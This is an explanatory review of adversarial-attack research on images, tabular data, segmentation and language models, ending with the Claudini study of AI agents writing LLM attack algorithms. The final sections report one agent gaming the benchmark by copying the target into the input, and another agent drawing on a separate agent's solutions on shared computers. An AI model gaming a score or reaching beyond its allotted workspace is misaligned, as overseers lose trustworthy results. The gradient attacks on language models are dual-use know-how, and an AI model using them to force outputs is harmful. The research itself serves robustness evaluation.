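Sheatsley and colleagues then trained a second model for each dataset on PGD examples and ranked the attacks again. The ℓ2 rankings changed most, especially on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the malware dataset MalMem. On MNIST, with computing time ignored, the ten best ℓ2 attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the PGD-trained model. Ten attacks picked at random would have had a median rank of about 288, so in this case random choice would have been better than choosing the attacks that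 did best on the ordinary model.

Giving computing time more weight made the attack rankings for ordinary and robust models more alike under ℓ2. That makes sense if an attack takes about as long on either model, because part of its score then stays the same. But under ℓ0 it made the rankings less alike, particularly for images, and this explanation doesn't account for that.

Most of the 1,690 tests comparing one component with another gave similar results on both kinds of model, and only 334 differed by ten percentage points or more. The next table shows some of the largest differences. Each figure is the share of matched pairs in which the first option scored better than the second.

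| Comparison | Dataset | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy against DLR | CIFAR-10 | 51% | 96% |
| No saliency map against DeepFool's map | CIFAR-10 | 30% | 74% |
| CW against DLR | CIFAR-10 | 49% | 81% |
| Cross-entropy against the correct class's logit | MalMem | 26% | 69% |
| No random start against a random start | MalMem | 55% | 90% |
| Adam against fixed steps | MalMem | 85% | 46% |
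| Cross-entropy against DLR | NSL-KDD | 86% | 55% |

The paper lists only the figures for robust models and the size of each change, so the figures for ordinary models are calculated from those and could be off by a point. In the last two rows, the direction of the change is inferred from the tests on ordinary models, where Adam won nearly every comparison and DLR won none.

Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that attacks using cross-entropy did better because their adversarial training used the same loss, and they conclude that an attack is very effective when its loss matches the one used in training.

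The evidence for this is mixed. Cross-entropy gained on CIFAR-10 and MalMem, but on NSL-KDD it lost most of its lead over DLR, even though training used the same loss. The ordinary models were also trained on cross-entropy, so matching the training loss can't by itself explain a change between the two kinds of model. One could even expect the opposite result, since adversarial training with PGD prepares a network specifically for attacks that use cross-entropy.

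### An apparent conflict over cross-entropy and DLR

Al-Najjar and Jelasity found that APGD was stronger with DLR than with cross-entropy on newer robust CIFAR-10 networks. This seems to contradict the 96% figure, but the two results come from very different tests.

| | Sheatsley and colleagues | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks compared | 144 pairs that differ only in the loss | APGD with each loss |
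| Score | Area over all budgets, usually with computing time included | Accuracy at one ℓ∞ budget, 8/255 |
| Network | A plain convolutional network | WideResNet-28-10 and the larger WideResNet-70-16 |
| Adversarial training | PGD, probably with three steps | A recent method that adds images from a diffusion model |
| Better loss | Cross-entropy, in 96% of comparisons | DLR, by about two points |

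The choice of attacks could explain the whole disagreement. Only six of the 144 pairs use APGD's optimizer with no saliency map and no change of variables (one with a random start and one without, for each of three norms), so cross-entropy could win about 96% of the comparisons even if DLR won all six. Many of the other pairs include a saliency map. On MNIST, DLR worked very badly with both maps under ℓ∞, although it did well with DeepFool's map under ℓ0.

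That doesn't explain why training made such a difference. Cross-entropy got only 51% with the same 144 pairs on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so something about the robust network favoured it.

The best attack may also depend on the score. An area score includes large perturbation budgets, where a different loss may work better, and a test at 8/255 alone can't show this.

The training also differed. For CIFAR-10, Sheatsley and colleagues list three "epochs" of PGD with a step size of 0.01. These are probably attack steps, because three such steps add up to 0.03, or about 8/255. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps, so the network in the 576-attack study may have been less robust than the usual test models.

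The age of the newer networks is unlikely to explain the conflict, because Croce and Hein had already found that APGD did better on average with DLR across 43 earlier models. Nobody has explained why adversarial training raised cross-entropy's share from 51% to 96%. The study's full list of individual attacks covers only the ordinary MNIST network, so it doesn't show which loss worked better for APGD itself on the robust CIFAR-10 network. Running APGD with both losses on that CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, and computing area scores for the WideResNets, would show how much of the conflict is real.

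### Whether the same few attacks keep winning

AttackBench provides a check on larger models. For this benchmark, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The benchmark's scores also cover all budgets.

| Norm | Best average score on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD's ℓ1 version |
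| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD |

σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are gradient attacks that look for the smallest successful change instead of searching within a fixed budget. For a given norm, then, the best attack was fairly stable across the two datasets. Across norms it was not. PDPGD came first under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 but scored only 39.3% under ℓ0.

σ-zero scored highest on each of the five CIFAR-10 models, between 96.7% and 99.8%, but the ranking of the other attacks changed from model to model. An ℓ0 version of PGD scored 91.0% on a k-winners-take-all network and 42.6% on an adversarially trained one. Another attack, VFGA, scored 94.3% on a model with a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, and 66.9% on an undefended model.

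Under ℓ∞, the top attacks' scores were too close to rank them. Targeted APGD led untargeted APGD by 0.1 points when Cinà and colleagues attacked images in batches, but untargeted APGD led 98.5% to 97.7% when they attacked one image at a time.

Targeted APGD's lead is much clearer in most tests at a single perturbation budget, but it usually gets more computation in those tests. AttackBench divides its 2,000 passes per image among ten trial budgets, which leaves about 100 gradient steps per budget to share among the target classes. AutoAttack gives targeted APGD 900 steps at one budget.

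The choice of software made more difference than the choice among the leading attacks. With one image at a time, the five best ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 scored between 93.6% and 98.5%, and PGD was fifth. APGD's score ranged from 97.5% in its original code to 77.5% in another library. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough, so they reach the limit on passes sooner.

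Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, such as one library's DeepFool crashing on certain class labels. A published claim that one attack beats another may therefore be true only of the two implementations compared.

### Tabular data with validity rules

All these tests let the attacker change each input number freely within the budget. That is reasonable for pixels but often not for tabular data, where each number is a named measurement. Sheatsley and colleagues included data on network traffic and phishing websites but didn't check whether the altered records could exist.

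Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, required every adversarial example to obey four kinds of rule:

- The attacker can't change certain features at all.
- Each feature has a minimum and a maximum.
- Some features must be whole numbers or one of a fixed set of categories.
- Features must be consistent with each other. A web address, for example, can't be shorter than the hostname inside it.

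An attack counted as a failure if its result broke any rule. The tests covered phishing addresses, credit scoring, the survival of intensive-care patients, and network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). For each dataset, the attacks targeted five kinds of neural network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

An earlier attack, CPGD, adapts PGD by subtracting a penalty from the loss when the input breaks a rule. Simonetto and colleagues replaced it with CAPGD, which adds APGD's momentum and step-size rule. CAPGD also starts once from the original input and once from a random point, and it repairs the input after each step. When one feature must equal a formula of others, such as their total, the repair recalculates that feature.

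The full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then tries MOEVA on any inputs where CAPGD fails. MOEVA is an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. It keeps a population of altered inputs, combines and mutates the better ones, and repeats this for 100 generations. The table shows robust accuracy for some of the 20 combinations of dataset and network.

| Dataset and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
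|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Credit, VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| Credit, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Over all 20 combinations, CPGD succeeded on only 132 inputs. CAPGD succeeded on all of those and on 6,597 others that neither CPGD nor another gradient attack could break. Each attack had ten steps per run. All four tasks have only two classes, so CPGD did worse because of its search, not because of cross-entropy's weakness with several wrong classes.

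Removing CAPGD's parts one at a time showed that different parts mattered on different datasets. Removing the adaptive step size raised TabNet's robust accuracy on the intensive-care data from 10.2% to 42.3%. Removing the repairs made a clear difference only on the credit data, where TabNet's robust accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4%.

Gradient attacks failed completely on the botnet data, which has 360 rules linking its features. CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks, while MOEVA reduced one network's accuracy to zero. On the intensive-care data, however, CAPGD beat MOEVA on all five networks.

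CAA had the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for it, on 19 of the 20 combinations. It was also faster than MOEVA alone wherever CAPGD could break many of the inputs quickly. On the phishing TabTransformer, CAA took 17 seconds and MOEVA took 75. On the botnet data, the time spent running CAPGD was wasted, so CAA was slightly slower than MOEVA.

Some of the remaining robustness was due only to a short search. RLN, another of the networks, kept 94.0% accuracy on the botnet data under CAA, even when Simonetto and colleagues raised the perturbation budget tenfold. Its accuracy fell below 40% when they doubled the number of MOEVA generations and to zero with 1,000 generations. Two other networks still resisted the attack. Increasing the number of gradient steps from 10 to 100 helped much less, lowering accuracy under CAA by at most 3.5 points on any dataset.

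### Image segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as "road" or "person", to every pixel, so an attacker has to cause 100,000 or more errors at once in a single image. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) shows that this makes cross-entropy a poor loss for the attack to maximize.

The attack adds up the loss over all pixels, and under cross-entropy a pixel's influence grows as the model becomes more wrong about it. If p is the probability of a pixel's correct class and there are K classes, the gradient g of its loss with respect to its logits satisfies

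K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖g‖² ≤ (1 − p)² + (1 − p).

The length of g is at most 0.33 for a pixel that the model still gets right with p = 0.9, but at least 0.99 for one that is already badly wrong, with p = 0.01. The attack therefore acts mostly on pixels that the model already misclassifies. This problem doesn't arise with an image classifier, which gives only one answer per image.

Croce and colleagues tried three replacements. Masked cross-entropy ignores pixels that the model already misclassifies. A balanced version also gives more weight to pixels from rare classes. The third loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and its gradient approaches zero as the prediction for a pixel becomes very wrong. They point out that this would be a drawback when attacking an image classifier.

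They also modified APGD to spend the first 30% of its steps with twice the permitted budget, the next 30% with 1.5 times the budget and the last 40% with the real budget, projecting the image back each time so that the final image stays within the limit. With the same number of steps, this was stronger than a normal run or several restarts in almost every case.

The SEA ensemble runs the attack once with each loss and keeps the result that is worst for the model on each image. The table shows the share of pixels that a robust model still classified correctly on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. CosPGD and SegPGD are earlier versions of PGD that adjust how much each pixel counts toward the loss.

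| Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | Jensen–Shannon | Masked cross-entropy | Balanced version | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 77.4% | 71.7% |
| 12/255 | 56.6% | 45.3% | 38.6% | 31.5% | 36.9% | 28.1% |

On this one model, the better loss depended on the perturbation budget. Masked cross-entropy was slightly weaker than Jensen–Shannon at 4/255 and seven points stronger at 12/255. Each single attack had 300 steps, so SEA's 900 steps don't explain the 14-point gap between SegPGD and masked cross-entropy at the largest budget. But part of that gap could come from the new search method rather than the loss.

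The best attack also depended on how Croce and colleagues measured the damage. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is a common alternative to pixel accuracy. For each class, it divides the area where the prediction and the truth overlap by the area that either covers, then averages over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. At 8/255, the balanced loss was three points weaker than SegPGD by pixel accuracy but three points stronger by mIoU, which it reduced to 38.4%, compared with 41.4% for SegPGD.

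*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) reports a wider test of ten attacks on 22 models trained to be robust. The attacks included four from another version of SEA, several that look for the smallest successful change, and two that replace PGD's fixed steps with a form of Adam. No attack was best everywhere, and different models were vulnerable to different attacks.

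Halmosi and colleagues took the worst result for each image and found almost no robustness in models trained on half clean and half adversarial images. For one network design on PASCAL VOC, pixel accuracy under attack was at most 0.5% for all three training methods that used this mixture. Training only on adversarial images raised it to between 39% and 46%, but most of the correct pixels were background, and accuracy on non-background pixels was only 8% to 9%.

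Halmosi and colleagues also retested two models that Croce and colleagues had trained. These had the highest pixel accuracy under attack of any in the study, but scored poorly when mIoU was averaged image by image. Under attack, they still segmented large objects well but did poorly on small ones, which pixel accuracy alone would not show.

### When plain PGD comes close

PGD comes closest to the best known attack when the target is an image classifier with standard adversarial training and reliable gradients. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, PGD with a suitable step size was less than one percentage point behind AutoAttack.

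The norm and the dataset also matter. In the tests by Al-Najjar and Jelasity, the gap between APGD with cross-entropy and targeted APGD was 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 but 3.0 under ℓ∞. With the same network design under ℓ∞, it was 5.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.2 on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. Plain PGD would probably trail targeted APGD by slightly more. With more classes, the cross-entropy gradient can be split among more wrong classes, but the number of classes isn't the only cause, because the gap was 4.3 points on SVHN, which has ten classes like CIFAR-10.

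Attacks also tend to perform similarly when the budget is very small or very large for the model. At 4/255, attacks could change few of the robust PASCAL VOC model's pixel predictions, and SegPGD was only 0.1 points behind SEA. The gap grew to 17.2 points at 12/255. For an undefended classifier, 8/255 is already so large that almost any attack reduces accuracy to zero. The largest differences appear at intermediate budgets, where errors are possible but hard to find.

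On tasks with two classes and no validity rules, PGD's usual loss guides it to errors as well as a margin loss would, apart from rounding error. PGD can then match a stronger attack if its steps and starting points are adequate. This no longer holds when the task has validity rules. CPGD left the accuracy of all five credit-scoring networks unchanged, while CAPGD cut one network's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%.

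## Searching for combinations automatically

The best attack depends on the model, the dataset and the norm, so an attacker may want to search for a new combination in each case. Sheatsley and colleagues could test all 576 of their combinations, but a search that also covers the order of the attacks and their settings can have millions of candidates. Researchers have therefore used genetic algorithms, statistical models and, in 2026, AI agents to decide which combinations to try.

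### Composite Adversarial Attacks

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for the best sequence of attacks. Each attack starts from the previous one's result, and the method keeps any successful adversarial example found along the way.

Their pool had 32 operations, seven of them for ℓ∞ budgets. The seven included PGD, the one-step fast gradient sign method, an attack that targets each wrong class in turn, and an operation that does nothing, which allows shorter sequences. Each operation could have one of eight step counts and one of eight perturbation limits. That gives 7 × 8 × 8 = 448 options for each position in a sequence, or about 90 million sequences of three.

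A genetic algorithm produced new attack sequences from the better ones, scoring each by the errors it caused and the number of gradients it computed. The search used 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and Mao and colleagues tested the best sequence on the 10,000 test images. The search took three days of processor time. Reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimization, which predicts good candidates from earlier results, each took five days and found weaker attacks.

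The winning ℓ∞ sequence targets each wrong class for 50 steps, then again for 25 steps, and finishes with 125 steps on a margin loss. With nine wrong classes, that makes 75 × 9 + 125 = 800 gradient steps. The table shows robust accuracy on three CIFAR-10 models. TRADES and MMA are variants of adversarial training. The step counts come from Mao and colleagues.

| Attack | Gradient steps | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | MMA |
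|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,000 | 51.95% | 53.47% | 50.04% |
| APGD | 1,000 | 51.27% | 53.25% | 49.88% |
| Best single attack in the pool | 900 | 50.12% | 52.01% | 41.85% |
| Best side-by-side ensemble | 800 | 49.58% | 51.51% | 41.56% |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 49.25% | 51.28% | 41.44% |
| Best sequence | 800 | 49.18% | 51.19% | 40.87% |

On the first model, the sequence lowered robust accuracy by 2.8 points more than PGD did. About two-thirds of that difference came from replacing PGD with the best single attack, which targets each wrong class, and the rest came from combining attacks. The sequence also beat the best ensemble by 0.4 points with the same number of steps.

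The step counts leave out the three days of searching, but an attacker can search once and use the resulting sequence on many models. Mao and colleagues found this sequence by attacking one adversarially trained model, then applied it to six others. Searching again for each model improved the result by at most 0.19 points. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, the reused sequence reduced robust accuracy to 38.3%, compared with 40.0% for AutoAttack.

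The search tended to select attacks that differed from each other. Combining PGD with its momentum version hardly helped because both maximize cross-entropy in similar ways, while adding an attack that used the margin loss caused new errors. When Mao and colleagues scored attack sequences by how well the resulting adversarial examples fooled a different network, the search instead selected simpler attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method.

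### Automating attacks on unusual defences

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which an expert designs for one particular defence. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the paper concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) then automated part of the process.

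Their system, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches over three kinds of component:

- **Changes to the model.** The system can remove a layer or replace its gradient with a simple approximation. It attacks this altered copy but counts a success only if the result also fools the real model.
- **Attacks and their settings.** There are eight attacks to choose from, including PGD, DeepFool, APGD and Square Attack.
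- **Losses.** The options include several formulas, targeted or untargeted, computed from logits or from probabilities.

The system first tries every possible change to the model, using APGD with cross-entropy to test each one. It then builds a list of three attacks, choosing each for its success on the images the earlier ones failed to break. To choose each attack, it tests 64 candidates on 100 images and keeps the best 16, tests those on 200 images and keeps the best four, then tests those on 400 images to pick one. This takes 11,200 image tests, compared with 25,600 for testing all 64 candidates on 400 images.

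Yao and colleagues compared the system with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defences. They gave AutoAttack the same gradient approximations, since its gradient attacks would otherwise have failed on some models. The last two columns give running times on one graphics processor, excluding search time.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Discovered attack | Time, AutoAttack | Time, discovered attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
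| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 59.53% | 59.51% | 638 minutes | 282 minutes |
| Adversarial training plus random rotations | 49.53% | 41.99% | 255 minutes | 462 minutes |
| k-winners-take-all | 19.82% | 11.11% | 49 minutes | 22 minutes |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 64.91% | 63.56% | 157 minutes | 100 minutes |
| The same, with a longer time limit | 64.91% | 17.70% | 157 minutes | 2,280 minutes |
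| Stutz and colleagues' adversarial example detector | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 minutes | 108 minutes |
| The same, with eight attacks instead of three | 77.64% | 26.87% | 101 minutes | 205 minutes |

On the five leading adversarially trained models, the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other. All the attacks the search found for these models were versions of APGD. They ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as AutoAttack, but finding them took 565 to 761 minutes per model, so the search saves time only if someone reuses the attacks.

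On ten of the 24 defences, the discovered attacks found adversarial examples for at least three percentage points more of the images than AutoAttack did. One of the ten, the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model, reached that threshold only because the longer time limit let the attack run about 15 times as long as AutoAttack. Extra computing time therefore explains part of the gain on that model, but not the 38-point gain on the detector, where the running times were nearly equal.

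The system also did fairly well compared with attacks designed by human experts. Stutz and colleagues' own best attack on their detector left 31.6% robust accuracy, and the search reduced this to 26.9% with eight attacks. On another detector, Tramèr and colleagues' handmade attack reduced robust accuracy to 0%, and the search reduced it to 3.1%. The fairly weak version of PGD that the search chose there worked because it didn't make the model suspiciously confident in its wrong answers.

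Across all the models, the search chose cross-entropy less often than DLR or a simple margin loss. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't use ideas outside its search space, so experts still have to invent new kinds of attack.

### Tuning a minimum-norm attack

A search can also stay within one attack. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) looks for the smallest change to an input that causes an error. It alternates between taking a step much like PGD's and adjusting the budget, the limit on the change's size. The budget shrinks when the model makes an error and grows when it doesn't. One run therefore gives the robust accuracy at every budget.

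Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, searched over the loss, optimizer and step-size schedule of the fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack, tuning each combination on 100 images. Averaged over nine robust CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was between 64% and 68% for combinations with a margin loss and between 83% and 96% for those with cross-entropy. AutoAttack matched the best combination at 64%. The FMN figures for individual models are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that they come from only about 50 images. That is enough to distinguish the two losses but too few to rank the best combinations.

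In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) repeated the search with DLR as a third loss. They tested 12 combinations of loss, optimizer and schedule on each of 12 models. For each combination, they used Bayesian optimization to minimize the median size of the successful changes. They tried 32 groups of settings, eight spread across the whole range and 24 chosen with a statistical model of the earlier results.

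DLR was part of the top-ranked combination on all nine CIFAR-10 models and on one of the three ImageNet models. Cross-entropy did much better than in the first study, coming second on one model and third on another. Its poor results in that study were probably due partly to the set-up, not only to the loss.

Tuning lowered robust accuracy by about two to four points compared with the original FMN. Mura and colleagues ran the top three combinations for each CIFAR-10 model on 1,000 new images. The best of the three beat APGD on seven of the nine models, by 0.1 to 1.4 points, but choosing the best after seeing the test results favours the new attack. The combination ranked first during tuning beat APGD on four models, tied on one and lost on four. They tested only the top-ranked combination on the three ImageNet models, and it beat APGD on all of them by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

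Each new model needs its own tuning. A single attack on 128 images took about 7.5 seconds, while tuning one combination took about 263 seconds and tuning all 12 took roughly 53 minutes.

### Why text is harder for PGD

PGD can raise a pixel from 0.500 to 0.508, but it can't make a similarly small change to a word, because a language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Two neighbouring tokens in the vocabulary have nothing between them and may have unrelated meanings.

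*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that can mix tokens. Each position in the text has a list of weights, one for every token in the vocabulary, that can't be negative and must add up to 1. Ordinary text puts a weight of 1 on one token and 0 on the others, but during the search a position can be 70% one token and 30% another. The model then receives the weighted average of the numbers that represent those tokens.

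A gradient step usually produces weights that are negative or don't add up to 1, so the attack projects them back to valid values. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a step might produce the weights 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1. The projection subtracts 0.2 from each and replaces negative results with zero, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The projection therefore restores the total to 1 and also tends to eliminate tokens.

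The attack must return real text, so it keeps only the token with the highest weight at each position. This conversion can ruin the result, because a mixture of 70% one token and 30% another may have the effect the attacker wants even though neither token has it alone. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255 causes a much smaller version of this problem in image attacks.

Geisler and colleagues reduce the error with a second projection, which limits how evenly the weights are spread. They measure the spread as 1 minus the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.42 for the mixture in the example and 0 for a single token. The attack also converts the weights to text after every step, tests the text and keeps the best version so far. In one example, the projections reduced the candidates for each position from about 65,000 tokens to about ten. Even so, the search sometimes ran for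 many steps before the converted text improved.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used alternative, avoids mixtures. It uses the gradient to make a shortlist of single-token replacements, then runs the model on them to see which one works best.

### AI agents that rewrite attacks

The earlier systems could choose only from options that researchers had listed. In *Claudini* (March 2026, later revised), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues asked AI coding agents to write new attack algorithms for language models.

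One benchmark tests pure search ability. The attack chooses 15 input tokens to make the model output a given series of ten random tokens. The target has no meaning for the attack to exploit. The score is the cross-entropy of the target, which is lower when the model is more likely to output it, so lower scores are better. Every attack has the same computing budget.

An agent started with the code and scores of more than 30 published attacks. In about 100 experiments, it repeatedly wrote a new version, ran it on five training targets and read the result. Panfilov and colleagues then tested the attacks on targets the agent had never seen. For comparison, they ran conventional tuning software on 25 of the published attacks, with 100 trials each. This software adjusts settings such as the step size but can't change the algorithm. The table shows results on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B.

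| Attack | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest existing method | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same method after conventional tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best attack by an agent using GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best attack by an agent using GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best attack by an agent using Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Best attack by an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

If these losses are averages over the ten tokens, a test loss of 4.02 corresponds to a probability of about 2% for each target token, and a loss of 0.26 to about 77%.

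### Which combinations worked

The agents made most of their progress by recombining and tuning known components. The winning attack combines two published methods, adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimization (ADC) and LSGM. ADC mixes tokens, as Geisler and colleagues' PGD does, but gradually forces each position toward a single token. LSGM, originally used with GCG, shrinks the gradient at certain layers so that more of the signal comes through the connections that skip them.

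Many other combinations failed. The next table shows the best training loss for some designs from the Claude agent's run, and how many extra variants the agent made by changing only the settings.

| Design | Tuned variants | Best loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with restarts, schedules, LSGM, momentum and a rule for stalled searches | 1 | 5.24 |
| GCG with LSGM and momentum, from one start | 1 | 4.15 |
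| PGD with LSGM | 0 | 8.66 |
| ADC with LSGM | 7 | 0.54 |
| ADC with sign-of-gradient steps | 0 | 10.65 |
| ADC with random changes when the search stalls | 21 | 0.37 |
| ADC with LSGM and losses added over restarts | 46 | 0.12 |

The first row was the agent's first attempt, which combined many tricks and did worse than the strongest existing method. Removing some of the tricks helped. LSGM was part of the winning design but gave a very poor result with PGD. However, the agent tried that pairing only once, while it tuned ADC with LSGM seven times. A few rounds of tuning might have improved the PGD version, but the gap was very large. Sign-of-gradient steps, which work well for ℓ∞ attacks on images, were among the worst changes to ADC.

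Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm among the results. They consider the rules for escaping a stalled search to be the main source of new ideas, but the best attack didn't use those rules.

### How much of the gain is tuning

The results for ADC suggest that tuning alone doesn't explain the winning design's lead, even though the design had 46 tuned variants. On new Qwen targets, ADC's loss was 8.62 with its original settings and 5.24 after 100 trials of conventional tuning. An early combination of ADC with LSGM reached 0.63 after only a few rounds of tuning, so tuning ADC alone doesn't explain most of the improvement.

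The later progress, from 0.54 to 0.12 in training, seems to come from tuning. The only structural change was summing the losses from several starting points instead of averaging them, which Panfilov and colleagues note is equivalent to changing the step size.

The results below show how much of that later progress carried over to other models. All figures are losses on new targets. The agent had used the first three models during its run but not the last two.

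| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 3.64 | 1.88 | 4.44 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 3.55 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 2.57 | 0.27 | 4.47 |
| ADC, conventionally tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 5.74 | 1.27 | 6.03 |
| I-GCG (an improved GCG), conventionally tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 2.01 | 1.86 | 2.51 |
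| ADC with LSGM, early version | 0.63 | 4.39 | 3.11 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1.88 |
| ADC with LSGM, final version | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.85 |

The final version was better than the early one on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-7B but worse on both models the agent hadn't used, and its average was almost the same. Losses varied a lot between targets, so some of these differences could be chance, but the results show little sign that the extra tuning produced a better attack in general.

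Conventional tuning also overfitted. Panfilov and colleagues tuned ADC only on Qwen, and the new settings improved it there but made it worse on all four other models.

The hybrids had the lowest average losses, but other attacks beat them on some models. On Llama-2-7B, plain PGD beat all the agent's designs, and tuned GCG did better still, with a loss of 3.05. On Gemma-2-2B, the original ADC beat every hybrid. Averaged over the five models, PGD did about as well as GCG, even though PGD has to convert its mixtures back into tokens.

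Tuning also matters for judging new attacks. It cut the strongest existing method's training loss on Qwen by more than half. A new attack with a loss of 2.0 would look much better than that method at its default settings but be weaker than the tuned version. Panfilov and colleagues therefore urge researchers to tune older attacks as thoroughly as their own.

### The library of earlier attacks

The agents depended heavily on the published attacks they started with. A run that began with only GCG reached a loss of 2.12, while the run that had the whole library reached 0.12. Panfilov and colleagues had to stop a GCG-only run and go back to an earlier point because an agent had found another agent's current solutions on the same computers and begun to build on them.

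The agents using Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 worked independently, and both arrived at ADC with LSGM. This makes it less likely that the combination won by luck, as the best of many candidates sometimes does. But both agents had the same library, so their agreement doesn't show that this is the best possible design.

### Overfitting to the score

A search can overfit by choosing settings that suit its training examples but work less well on others. The agents tuned their attacks on only five targets per model. The GPT-5.5 agent's best attack had a loss of 1.06 on those targets and 2.10 on new ones. For the GLM 5.1 agent, the losses were 1.89 and 3.64.

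Testing on new targets reveals this kind of overfitting, but it can miss a flaw in the benchmark. Within eight attempts, the GPT-5.5 agent found that it could copy the target into the input, because the input has room for 15 tokens and the target has only ten. A language model often repeats what it has just read, so this gave the search an excellent starting point. The shortcut works for any target, so it also did well on new ones. Its training loss of 0.09 and test loss of 0.04 were both the lowest on Qwen. Panfilov and colleagues noticed the shortcut by looking at what the agent had done, told the agent not to use it and left it out of the main comparison.
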